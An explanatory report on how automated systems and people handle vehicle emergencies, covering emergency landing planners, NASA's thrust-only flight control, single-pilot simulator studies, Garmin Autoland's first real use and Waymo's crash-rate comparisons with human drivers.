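In both studies, the planner started with the information that the aircraft had no thrust, which the real crew did not know. The left engine's fan speed had fallen from 82% to 35% and the right engine's to 15%, but neither engine had stopped. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart them because he couldn't tell how badly they were damaged. More than a minute after the bird strike, the captain remarked that the left engine was "coming back up a little bit".

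Atkins suggests starting the planner automatically when the throttles are at a normal setting and the engines produce no thrust. Flight 1549 shows how hard it would be to choose the threshold. A program that waited to see whether the engines recovered could use up most of the 28 seconds, while one that reacted quickly might advise a crew to make a steep turn over a city because of a fault that was about to clear.

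The planner was also given the glide ratio. Paul and colleagues designed a way to measure it in flight by comparing the distance covered with the height lost. This improves on a fixed figure because it accounts for damage and leftover thrust without anyone having to predict them. However, the method needs about 10 seconds of steady descent, and the aircraft kept climbing until 16 seconds after the captain's call, so the first reliable measurement could not have arrived until about 26 seconds after the call. On this flight, the planner would have had to rely on a figure chosen beforehand.

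The programmers also chose the planners' goal, which was to find a runway. Neither planner has any information about terrain or rivers, so neither could have chosen to land on the Hudson, as the captain did. From 28 seconds after the bird strike until touchdown, about three minutes, Atkins's planner would have produced no landing plan.

*Where to Land* (Idicula, Akametalu and colleagues, 2015), from a NASA project, describes a planner that looks for the place where a landing would do the least harm, whether or not it is a runway. Its map of the New York area gives each small square a harm score based on population, land use and geography. For each height between 1,000 and 4,000 feet, the designers calculated in advance which places a gliding airliner could reach. The planner lays the set for the aircraft's height over the map, adds up the scores across the strip of ground that the aircraft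 would cover in each possible landing, and picks the landing with the lowest total. One of the eight test cases copies flight 1549.

A planner like this can consider landing on a river because it treats water as part of the map. Its choices still depend on the penalties its designers set, including how they weigh loss of life against damage to property. The version tested on the flight 1549 scenario also didn't have to diagnose the fault, because it handles only the loss of both engines, which its designers specified in advance.

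A planner can fail to find a route that exists. Paul and colleagues' planner found no route to Teterboro, although they landed there themselves in a simulator. It also fails when the aircraft is directly above the runway. Gauci, Zammit and Galea solved that case with a different method in *A Genetic Algorithm for Trajectory Generation in Engine-Out Emergency Landing Scenarios*. The computer starts with 200 candidate routes, combines and varies the better ones, and repeats this 50 times. In the cases they timed, this took at least 200 seconds on a laptop, nearly as long as flight 1549 stayed in the air after losing its engines. They report that the method usually settled on an answer within the first few rounds, so a faster version seems possible.

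*Emergency trajectory generation for fixed-wing aircraft* (Paul, 2018) extended the earlier planner to include a steady wind, and the planner still needed only 40 to 60 milliseconds to calculate a route. In one test based on flight 1549, the wind made a runway reachable that would have been out of range in still air, though wind can also put a runway out of reach.

A pilot may fail to land even when a planner has found a route to the runway. In the NTSB's simulator, four of the six attempts to return immediately to runway 22 failed, even though Paul and colleagues found routes to that runway for at least the first 24 seconds. An autopilot might follow a route more accurately than a pilot, but a gust or a slightly wrong glide ratio would affect both. A crew deciding whether to turn back over Manhattan would therefore want to know the probability of success, and these planners only show whether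 a route exists. One goal of the Worldwide Computing Laboratory, where Paul and colleagues work, is to estimate that probability, accounting for uncertainty in the wind, the glide ratio and the pilot's accuracy.

Most of this work has been done in simulation, but *Autonomous Emergency Landing for Fixed-Wing Aircraft with Energy Constrained Closed-Loop Prediction* (Deal, Nichols and Mazumdar, 2024) describes testing a planner on a real aircraft whose propeller was deliberately disabled in flight.

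### NASA's thrust-only flight computer

The crew of United 232 steered with their engines because they had no other controls left. NASA engineers then tested whether a computer could do this better. They used real aircraft, which makes their tests more convincing than the glide studies in that respect.

They first measured how well pilots could control an aircraft by hand using only the throttles. In several types of aircraft, pilots could usually keep the flight path and direction within 2 to 4 degrees of what they wanted. That is accurate enough to stay in the air and head for an airport, but much too imprecise for landing on a runway. The engines respond slowly, and the aircraft keeps rising and sinking in the long cycle that troubled the United crew.

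NASA's system, called propulsion-controlled aircraft, has a computer time the thrust changes. According to Warwick, who reported on the tests for FlightGlobal, the pilot uses two ordinary autopilot knobs. One sets the rate of climb or descent, which the computer controls by raising or lowering the thrust of the engines together. The other sets the direction, which the computer controls by giving one engine more thrust than the other. For a right turn, it speeds up the left engine. The computer keeps comparing the aircraft's path with the one the pilot selected and adjusts the thrust before an error grows into a large swing.

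The F-15 fighter provided a direct comparison between a human and a computer. Kolano, also writing for FlightGlobal, reports that when the NASA test pilot Gordon Fullerton flew it with manual throttles, even cruising safely took practice, and the team thought a safe landing unlikely. In April 1993 the aircraft landed safely with the computer controlling the thrust, a landing that a highly skilled pilot probably could not have made alone.

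On 29 August 1995, Fullerton landed an MD-11, the successor to United 232's DC-10, at Edwards in California. According to NASA, it was the first time a transport aircraft had landed using only the engines for control. Burken, Maine and colleagues confirm in *Longitudinal Emergency Control System Using Thrust Modulation Demonstrated on an MD-11 Airplane* that the control surfaces were locked. The engineers had changed only the software in the aircraft's existing computers. After a 25-hour flight test programme, Burcham, Burken and colleagues (1997) concluded in *Development and Flight Test of an Emergency Flight Control System* that a pilot could use the system to fly to an airport and land safely.

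The system might not have saved United 232. The DC-10 lacked the digital engine controls that the software requires. It also had a damaged tail and kept pulling to the right, while the MD-11 was intact and had its controls locked in a known position. Still, the MD-11 tests show that much of the randomness the NTSB had found in manual landings came from the limits of human timing.

NASA's engineers turned the United crew's improvised method into software, and the computer carried it out far more precisely than the crew had. The computer outperformed people at skill-based control, but in the tests Fullerton still decided where to go and chose the rate of descent. He also knew from the start that the normal controls were unavailable.

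Airlines did not adopt the system quickly. Defense Daily's *System enables safe landings with total failure of normal flight controls* reports that the president of the Air Line Pilots Association later asked Congress to look at certifying it and paying to install it. The union said that 1,607 of the 3,447 aircraft flown by American airlines, about 47%, had no mechanical backup for their flight controls. The computer the union wanted in the cockpit gives pilots a new way to fly a crippled aircraft without replacing them.

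### Comparing a car with a model driver

Engineers can reconstruct car crashes too, by running automated driving software in a simulation of the original collision. They also need to know what a good human driver would have done. Researchers can't ask volunteers to relive a fatal crash on a real road, but they can use a reference driver model, which computes how an attentive human would react. If the software avoids a crash that the model does not, that is some evidence that the software responds better than an attentive person.

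The result depends heavily on the reaction time assumed for the model driver. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is travelling at 20 metres per second, about the speed of the Uber car in Tempe, when a pedestrian 52 metres ahead becomes a recognisable danger, and that the model driver brakes at 7 metres per second squared. With a reaction time of one second, the car stops in about 49 metres and just misses her. With one and a half seconds, it needs about 59 metres and hits her at roughly 21 miles per hour. If the software's car hits her at 10 miles per hour, the software does worse than the first model driver and better than the second, although both reaction times are believable for an attentive person.

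The researchers also have to decide when the danger became recognisable, a difficulty like that of choosing when to start the clock on flight 1549. If a driverless-car company runs the comparison itself, it makes both decisions about a product it wants to sell. Outsiders can check the result only if the company publishes those decisions.

The results also depend on which driver the software replaces. Many fatal crashes begin with a driver who is drunk or speeding. Software in that driver's place prevents the crash by obeying the speed limit, which is a real safety benefit, but it never faces an emergency. To learn how it handles one, researchers have to put it in the car that the drunk or speeding driver is about to hit. A total that combines the two kinds of case can be impressive while revealing little about emergency responses.

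### Computer copilots in simulated failures

Unlike a planner or a thrust controller, which handles a single problem, a computer copilot would have to notice different kinds of trouble and discuss them with the pilot. In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021) built a simple one for a simulated air taxi that can take off vertically. It follows written rules and doesn't use a language model.

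The computer copilot was tested in two emergencies. In one, tall buildings interfere with the satellite navigation. The copilot detects that the position no longer matches two other sensors, calculates the correct position and warns the pilot, who can agree or disagree. In the other, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and calls off the landing. The copilot then suggests other landing sites, with reasons, and the pilot chooses one.

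Because the copilot follows explicit rules, the researchers could prove mathematically that it always meets certain requirements, and they found several design errors in the process. One requirement is that if the pilot disagrees that a sensor is unreliable, the aircraft must keep using that sensor. This protects pilots when the computer is wrong, as the Boeing 737 MAX crews needed, but it also lets a confused pilot overrule a correct warning. The researchers also assumed that the pilot replies to every warning, and left late or missing replies for later work. This is a serious omission, because the crew of Air France 447 never called for the procedure that matched their problem.

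The test is also limited because the designers wrote the emergencies first and then wrote rules to deal with them. The copilot's success is therefore little evidence that it could handle a third emergency they had not considered.

A copilot based on a language model might cope with a wider range of situations, since it wouldn't need a separate rule for each. But engineers could not verify it by checking a short list of rules. Famous accidents would also be poor tests, because its training text almost certainly includes many accounts of them. If it recommended landing in the Hudson when given the US Airways 1549 emergency, it might only be repeating what the captain did. Researchers would need to invent failures that appear in no accident report, start them without warning during a normal flight, and include some false alarms in which the right response is to do nothing.

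## Simulator experiments with pilots and drivers

In the most relevant recent simulator study, researchers left one pilot alone at the controls of a modern airliner. They did not add a computer to do the missing colleague's job, so the study is mainly evidence about working without a colleague.

### The A350 study

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes how nine two-pilot crews flew two emergencies in an Airbus A350 training simulator in Munich in September 2024. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the study for a project on extended minimum-crew operation, in which one pilot rests during the cruise. The researchers always had the captain rest while the other pilot flew, because a captain left alone might have made every decision without consulting anyone.

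The captains stayed awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar. The researchers imitated sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, by barring the captains from operating anything or joining in decisions for 15 minutes after the call to return. During that time, the captains could look at the displays and listen to a briefing.

The first emergency was medical and deliberately ambiguous. On a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires, about 20 minutes from Lisbon, the cabin crew reported that a passenger felt dizzy. Ten minutes later he was unconscious. After another ten minutes he had regained consciousness, and a doctor on board thought he was stable. Five minutes after that he had a heart attack, and the doctor wanted the aircraft to land at once. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon, the obvious place to divert, worsened until the airport closed.

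Four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second message, and the other five waited for the last message. Those who called early tended to have less work because they could share the later decisions. Those who waited said that experienced pilots tend to wait because they want to reach the destination. One participant named operational pressure as the main reason for not waking the captain immediately, even though the flight was simulated.

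One pilot who was flying alone headed for Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the mistake while explaining his decision to the captain, and they went to Faro instead. This suggests that having to explain a decision to a colleague can help a pilot catch a mistake. Captains missed things too. In another crew, the returning captain was the first to pick Lisbon, unaware that it had closed. A third crew chose an airport so close that they had to descend steeply. They messaged to ask about medical care there but never checked for a reply, even though the captain was already back in his seat.

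The second emergency was mechanical. The A350 has two hydraulic systems, called yellow and green, with an electrical backup. Ten minutes into the solo period, on the way to San Francisco, the yellow system overheated. The crews' instructions listed this type of alarm as a reason to call the captain, and all nine pilots did so within a few minutes. As the captain sat down, the green system lost its fluid. Each pilot then had to deal with both failures and plan a diversion alone, because the rules forbade the captain to help.

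All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. One accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure and noticed only because this set off another alarm. He later attributed the mistake to his workload.

On a scale from 0 to 10, the pilots' median rating for mental demand was 7.9 when flying alone and 3 in the medical emergency. Two pilots rated flying alone at the maximum of 10 and a third rated it 8.1. Niedermeier and Buch concluded that these three were near their limits. Two others rated the same task zero, so the ratings probably reflect temperament as well as difficulty.

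The ratings may also understate how hard the task was. In six of the nine runs, the captain broke the 15-minute rule and started helping, often by calculating landing distances. Several pilots called the rule artificial. Captains would probably break it in a real emergency too, when they might still be half asleep.

Each lone pilot had to decide how much to do without the captain. One kept flying towards Iceland, away from the airports in Britain, until the captain could take part. In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot began a diversion before the captain had returned and completed the recovery period. Niedermeier and Buch report that four of those eight crews later changed the destination.

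Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculation, although the failure had not affected it. The calculation therefore called for a runway of more than 3,400 metres. The nearest was in London, about an hour farther away, while the display showed a red message to land as soon as possible. Niedermeier and Buch write that all three crews accepted the longer flight, but their table of results lists only two that chose London. They could not establish whether the pilots forgot the reversers or left them out as a safety margin. A deliberate choice would be defensible, because it accepts more risk in the air to reduce the risk on the runway. Both pilots took part in the final choice of airport, so flying alone may not explain the omission.

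### What nine crews can show

The pilots credited much of their success to the aircraft. The autopilot kept working after both hydraulic failures, and the display listed the faults and the steps for handling them. One captain thought the same emergency would have been "really hard" in an older Airbus A330 or A340, and a pilot flying alone said the same about flying by hand. Niedermeier and Buch conclude that the autopilot was essential. This is good evidence that computers can assist pilots, but the experiment did not test whether a computer could choose the airport.

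The computer also did most of the diagnosis by detecting and naming each hydraulic fault. Several crews suggested that unreliable airspeed, the problem that began the Air France 447 accident, would be a harder test. But they thought it very unlikely on an A350, which has several independent ways of calculating speed.

Niedermeier and Buch don't claim statistical weight for their results and say that they looked for hazards but didn't try to measure how often they occur. Their caution is justified because one accidental disconnection in nine runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1% to nearly 50%. No crew flew the same emergencies with both pilots on duty throughout, so we also can't tell which of the errors a normal crew would have avoided.

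### Why the project could not show equal safety

The project's overall assessment combined this study with a second simulator experiment, a survey of pilots and reviews of earlier research. In *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Zon and Roelen (2025) conclude that nobody can currently show that flying with one pilot resting is as safe as flying with two on duty. They identify three main gaps.

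One remaining problem is detecting when a lone pilot is no longer fit to fly. In a 1971 experiment, pilots pretended to become subtly incapacitated, and their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, 90 seconds on average. Even that could be hard for a machine to match, because a colleague can notice many different signs, such as sweating or an illogical command, and then ask a question. Cameras and heart-rate sensors each detect only some of these signs. Software that looks for odd commands has few commands to check during the cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods.

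The lone pilot also has nobody to check their work. A computer could check some predictable tasks, but Zon and Roelen found no technology or procedure that could replace a second person's checks on the rest. People who check their own decisions may repeat the misunderstanding that caused an error.

Sleep inertia, the grogginess after waking, remains unresolved and can last up to 35 minutes, according to the research reviewed. In the second simulator experiment, which used an Airbus A320, crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not one pilot had just been resting. However, few crews took part, and the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. Fatigue in the pilot who stayed awake may be the bigger problem. In 80% of the crews, pilots reported high fatigue while flying alone, and several believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

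These gaps could combine in a sudden loss of cabin pressure. At 35,000 feet, a person typically has 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask. Zon and Roelen assume that a suitable aircraft would start its descent automatically, but it is unclear whether the second pilot would still be conscious to help.

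The project did not show that the new arrangement is equally safe, but that doesn't prove it is more dangerous. Manufacturers gave the project no details of the systems they are developing, so the researchers could not judge how well those would work. Supporters can fairly say that the project assessed a future cockpit mostly with today's equipment. Still, those who want to remove a pilot have to show that doing so is equally safe, and they had not done so.

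### The single-pilot paradox

With only one pilot on board, there is no second pilot to wake. Complete medical incapacitation is rare. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) cites a study that found no more than about 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Milder impairment seems to be far more common. European pilots surveyed for the project reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per thousand flight hours. That figure is rough, because the survey did not define "subtle incapacitation" and the answers probably include ordinary tiredness.

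*Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) also cites American accident data from the 1980s. On scheduled airline flights, 51 pilots became incapacitated, and the other pilot recovered the aircraft every time. On charter and similar flights, there were 32 cases, in which 32 people died, all on aircraft with a single pilot.

To protect passengers if the pilot collapsed, the aircraft would have to detect the collapse, almost instantly if it was near the ground. It would then have to complete or abandon a take-off, or choose an airport, fly there and land. An aircraft with all these abilities can more or less fly itself. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck conclude that the pilot's added value would then lie in making decisions when something unforeseen happens. Bainbridge warned designers against creating this kind of monitoring job.

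They think a person is still needed for those decisions because automation lacks the "contextual understanding" of a trained pilot. They base this on published research, and the project never compared a pilot's decisions with a computer's. Their view reasonably describes the fixed-logic systems now in airliners, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between pilots and automation newer software could close.

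The paradox is also less complete than it first appears, because a computer needs less skill to take over from a collapsed pilot than to replace a healthy one. An aircraft might fly itself well enough for that rare event, but not well enough to do without a pilot on every flight. The harder case is a conscious pilot whom the computer would have to overrule, such as the one who crashed the Germanwings flight.

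A second pilot who watches several flights from the ground can still become bored and then suddenly overloaded, and also depends on a radio link that must be reliable and secure against attack.

### Airbus, the unions and EASA

In 2022, Airbus described extended minimum-crew operation as an ambition for long-haul flights. According to Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, Airbus's aims for the aircraft included managing drowsiness and incapacitation, reducing workload, giving more help with system failures and preserving the pilot's role. These aims correspond to most of the weaknesses the project later found. The manufacturers' main argument is that automation already does most of the work in cruise.

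Airline pilots already spend time alone at the controls while the other pilot rests. European guidance allows one pilot to take a controlled rest of up to 45 minutes in the seat, followed by 20 minutes to recover. The new solo periods would last two hours or more, and the resting pilot would be out of the cockpit. Zon and Roelen expect little economic benefit unless regulators relax the limits on pilots' working hours to suit the new arrangement, and they found no sign that regulators would do so.

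Pilots' unions welcomed the project's conclusion. Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* quotes the European Cockpit Association, which called the conclusion "not a final verdict" but a reminder that safety must come before commercial convenience. The Canadian president of the Air Line Pilots Association told AviTrader that having two pilots on the flight deck is safest. Both unions and manufacturers have a stake in the question, since it affects pilots' jobs and aircraft sales. The project's evidence supports the unions' position for today's cockpits, but it can't show that two pilots will always be safer than one.

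In January 2025, before the project ended, EASA moved its target for a decision from 2027 to 2030, according to Mexico Business News' *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030*. After the final reports came out in June, it made one-pilot cruise part of its work on a "smart cockpit" instead of starting to write new rules, as AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* explains. The smart cockpit would include tools to monitor the crew's alertness and reduce their workload. Gilbert, in *EASA Pauses Research into Single-pilot Flight Operations*, quotes the agency as saying that this technology must first be shown to be beneficial in normal two-pilot flights.

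This order is sensible because researchers could record an incapacitation detector's false alarms and missed cases while a second pilot is there to correct it. That would not settle the whole question, though, because a pilot with a colleague to talk to may stay more alert than one who is alone.

### Startle and surprise

Startle is a reflex response to something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise is what people feel when events don't match their expectations, and it can happen without a sudden or intense trigger. Either can interrupt a pilot when a quick response matters most.

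Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested how much surprise affects pilots' responses to emergencies. In a Boeing 747 simulator, 18 airline pilots faced emergencies that pilots regularly practise, including a stall and an engine failure on take-off. They responded correctly and in similar ways when an emergency was presented as it was in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly.

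Landman and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*. All 20 pilots had practised recovering from a stall, but they followed the recovery steps less well when the stall came without warning.

These results weaken the claim that simulator practice gives pilots reliable intuition about rare emergencies. A pilot who knows that an engine is about to fail can rehearse the response without learning to recognise the failure. Less predictable training should help. A computer has no startle reflex, and if its designers planned for an emergency, it will respond the same way whether or not the crew is surprised. A second pilot also offers some protection, since the two pilots may not become confused at the same moment.

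### Which skills fade

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested whether pilots who rely on automation forget how to fly. Sixteen airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks involved in flying by hand, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

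In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) measured how precisely 126 airline pilots flew an approach by hand, using only basic instruments. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, flew less precisely, and recent practice mattered more than total experience.

The two studies are compatible, because flying can be less precise and still be acceptable. Together they suggest that lack of practice does some harm to manual flying skills and more to thinking skills. This supports Bainbridge's warning about diagnostic skill and counts against the view that computers should do the flying while people supply the judgement. Airlines could have crews practise navigation and diagnosis without automated help, as well as landings.

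### How long drivers need to take over

When a Level 3 car signals its driver to take over, the driver may be reading or watching a film. Researchers have tested this handover many times in driving simulators. They usually measure the time from the signal until the driver first brakes or steers.

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of how long drivers take to resume control from automation in *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving*. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds. At 110 kilometres per hour, a car travels about 83 metres in 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer when they were holding a phone or another device, and less time when the situation was urgent or they had already taken over once in the same experiment.

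That spread is between the averages of groups of drivers. Individual drivers vary more. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) told 26 drivers to take over when there was no emergency. The fastest needed 1.9 seconds and the slowest 25.7. Some of the slow drivers may have seen no reason to hurry, but car designers still can't assume that every driver will respond quickly.

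Drivers also need time to drive well after they take back the controls. In *Transition to Manual* (Merat et al., 2014), drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after the automation switched off. A car on a motorway travels more than a kilometre in that time.

A handover can therefore work when the software can predict well in advance that the driver will have to take over, for instance near the end of a motorway, but not when a pedestrian steps into the road. The software in Tempe recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, less than half the average takeover time. In emergencies this short, the car has to respond by itself or the driver has to be paying attention already.

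### What a simulator leaves out

People in a simulator are in no physical danger. Without fear, they may think more clearly than they would in a real emergency, or they may take the simulated one less seriously. The social consequences of a decision are also missing. Almost all the pilots in the A350 study mentioned the pressure not to wake a colleague without good reason, which the researchers had no way to recreate.

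Experiments are also too short to produce the boredom that builds up over months. The lone A350 pilots waited only ten minutes for something to happen. The Uber operator in Tempe had supervised the same route 73 times, which few laboratories could pay volunteers to do.

It is hard to truly surprise people in a simulator experiment because they expect something to happen. The A350 crews even knew beforehand that each solo period would end early. This probably made them more alert than they would be on a real night flight over the Atlantic.

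Other features of the A350 study may have made the pilots look worse than they would in service. Most were paired with a stranger from another airline, and they were using new procedures and an unfamiliar landing calculator. The two kinds of bias have opposite effects, and nobody knows which is larger. They matter less when researchers compare the same kind of people under two conditions, as in the experiments on surprise, because most of them affect both conditions. Absolute figures, such as how often a lone pilot would choose a closed airport, are much more affected, and reliable ones have to come from vehicles in everyday use.

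## The record of emergency systems and driverless cars in service

Vehicles in everyday use face real emergencies, which can kill the people on board. Records of these emergencies are uneven because operators count some outcomes carefully and others hardly at all. Automatic systems now in service range from fighter jet software that acts for a few seconds to taxis that drive all day.

### The fighter that pulls up by itself

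Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground. The US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) lists blackouts in hard turns, disorientation, fixation on a target, distraction and overload among the causes. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent them. The Air Force began installing it across its F-16 fleet in 2013, and the newer F-35 received it in 2019.

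The software takes the aircraft's position from GPS and the shape of the ground from a stored digital map. It continuously predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with the terrain. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery starts the moment the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The autopilot then rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 G, five times the force of gravity, until the aircraft is clear of the ground. Air Combat Command says one design requirement is that the system should activate only when the aircraft would otherwise collide with the ground.

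The Germanwings crash raised the problem that software cannot easily tell whether a pilot has a good reason to fly towards the ground. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by leaving a fighter pilot on a low attack run in control until moments before impact, when there is hardly any reason to carry on. Airliners could not simply copy this, because they are not built for a 5-G pull. A similar program would have to step in much earlier, when the crew might still be about to level off or, like the crew of US Airways 1549, to land on a river. Auto GCAS also has a pilot override, according to Defence Blog, and a suicidal airline pilot could use a similar one.

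AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits the system (Auto GCAS) with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. By May 2020, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, had counted 10 pilots and nine aircraft saved. These claims are fairly convincing, because the software acts only when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, and an unconscious pilot could not have recovered. AFRL also says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes. Confirming that figure would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent, not just its saves. Judging the system fairly would also require the number of times it pulled up without cause.

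### Autoland's first emergency

In 1999 a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost cabin pressure and flew on for nearly four hours with nobody answering the radio, then crashed in South Dakota, killing all six people on board. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that this accident directly inspired Garmin's Emergency Autoland. A passenger or pilot can start the system with one button. It also starts by itself in some cases, for instance after another Garmin program has put the aircraft into a sustained emergency descent because cabin pressure is low. Autoland then picks an airport, flies there, lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

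Garmin first won certification for Autoland in 2020, but nobody used the system from start to finish in a real emergency until 20 December 2025. That day a Beechcraft King Air with two pilots and no passengers was climbing out of Aspen, Colorado, when it suddenly lost cabin pressure at about 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver. On the way it broadcast its registration, its destination and the words "pilot incapacitation", although both pilots were conscious.

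The pilots' employer, Buffalo River Aviation, explained their decision in a statement in King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*. They chose to leave the system on and watch it, ready to take over, because the aircraft was in cloud over mountains, ice was forming on it, and they did not know why the pressure had failed. The pilots had not spoken publicly when The Air Current examined the case, so this account of their thinking is second-hand.

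The system made the false announcement because its rule treats a lasting loss of pressure as a sign that the crew can no longer fly. The rule is reasonable, since people without oxygen pass out quickly at that height, but the software could not detect that the two people in the cockpit were wearing masks and watching the instruments. It flew the aircraft well, and the false announcement did no harm. In busier airspace, however, a controller who believed that the crew were unconscious might not have asked them anything.

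The pilots supplied the contextual judgement by deciding that the computer should carry on. Autoland's design then restricted their use of the radio. Another pilot nearby recorded one of them saying that they could transmit only on the emergency frequency, and someone else replied that they would have to cancel Autoland to change frequency. Garmin had expected frightened passengers at the controls and had limited what they could touch. The flight manual supplement also omitted that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again, which a supervising pilot would want to know. If a vehicle had strayed onto the runway, the pilots would have had to see it and take over.

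Automatic landing systems on airliners need duplicate or triplicate equipment because crews use them on ordinary flights. Garmin persuaded regulators to accept a lower standard for its system on the grounds that an aircraft with no working pilot will probably crash anyway. Phil Straub, who runs Garmin's aviation division, called this a "post-catastrophic" situation. Suppose, with invented figures, that the system crashes on one landing in 200 and a healthy crew on one in 2,000. Using the system would greatly improve the odds for passengers whose pilot has collapsed, but it would make a healthy crew ten times as likely to crash. On this flight, ice, cloud and an unexplained fault may have made the crew's own odds much worse than usual, so their choice could well have been right. Nobody can work out whether it was, because neither Garmin nor the FAA has said which requirements were relaxed.

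The FAA told The Air Current that it was investigating. Nearly six months after the flight, AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026) reported no findings and quoted Garmin as saying that it was learning from the event and that the system had "performed as expected". By then more than 2,000 aircraft carried Autoland. One success is weak evidence that the system is reliable across all of them, because even a system that worked only 5% of the time would have a one in twenty chance of succeeding on its first attempt. Most of the evidence for trusting Autoland therefore has to come from Garmin's test flights.

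It is also unclear whether the flight counts as a save. Similarly, Cirrus credits the whole-aircraft parachute on its small aeroplanes with saving 270 lives, but some of the pilots could conceivably have landed normally.

### Waymo's crash rates

Driverless taxis have produced far more data than either aircraft system. Waymo publishes a running comparison between its cars and human drivers in five American urban areas. By the end of June 2026, it covered 271.3 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat.

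| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |

The benchmark predicts about 58 crashes with serious injury or death over that distance, and Waymo's cars were in about three. The figures include every crash of the given type, whoever was at fault.

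Waymo's crash figures come from reports that federal rules require it to file. The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates, excluding motorways. Waymo adjusts the human figures to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crashes are more common in dense districts. It also raises the human injury rate, because government researchers estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police. Even without this last increase, the human rate would be about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's would be 74% lower.

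Waymo chose these methods, measured the miles and wrote the page. Outsiders can repeat the calculation because Waymo's researchers have published the methods in peer-reviewed journals and its crash reports are public, but they cannot check the mileage as easily. Koopman, quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), objects that such safety dashboards can serve as publicity and play down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents.

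The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) sought a fair comparison in a different way, by reading the written account of each driverless-car crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judging whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They judged that 22% of the 736 crashes, which involved several companies, definitely or possibly met this standard. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes over about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below the human rate (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75% below).

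Both studies find that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but their estimates of the human rate differ widely. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 human injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's correction for unreported crashes. Much of the rest probably comes from geography, because the IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area and Waymo's gives extra weight to the crowded streets its taxis use. Waymo's weighting is more realistic, but it shows how much the percentage reduction depends on the choice of benchmark. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is well below both human figures.

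In Austin, the IIHS study found Waymo's rate 3% higher than the human rate, but based on only two crashes. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives 4%, presumably because of rounding. For crashes involving cyclists, Waymo's rate was 19% higher, but this is based on only three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to nearly four times as high. Waymo's newer and larger record has 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than its benchmark. Nearly half of Waymo's cars in the IIHS sample were empty when they crashed, which reduces injuries regardless of how well the cars drive.

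Critics also object to comparing driverless cars with the average human driver, who may be drunk or tired, or driving an old car without automatic braking. A comparison with recent cars addresses part of this objection. Waymo describes a study of 25 million miles, carried out with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. The drivers of those cars could still have been drunk, but Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive people because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

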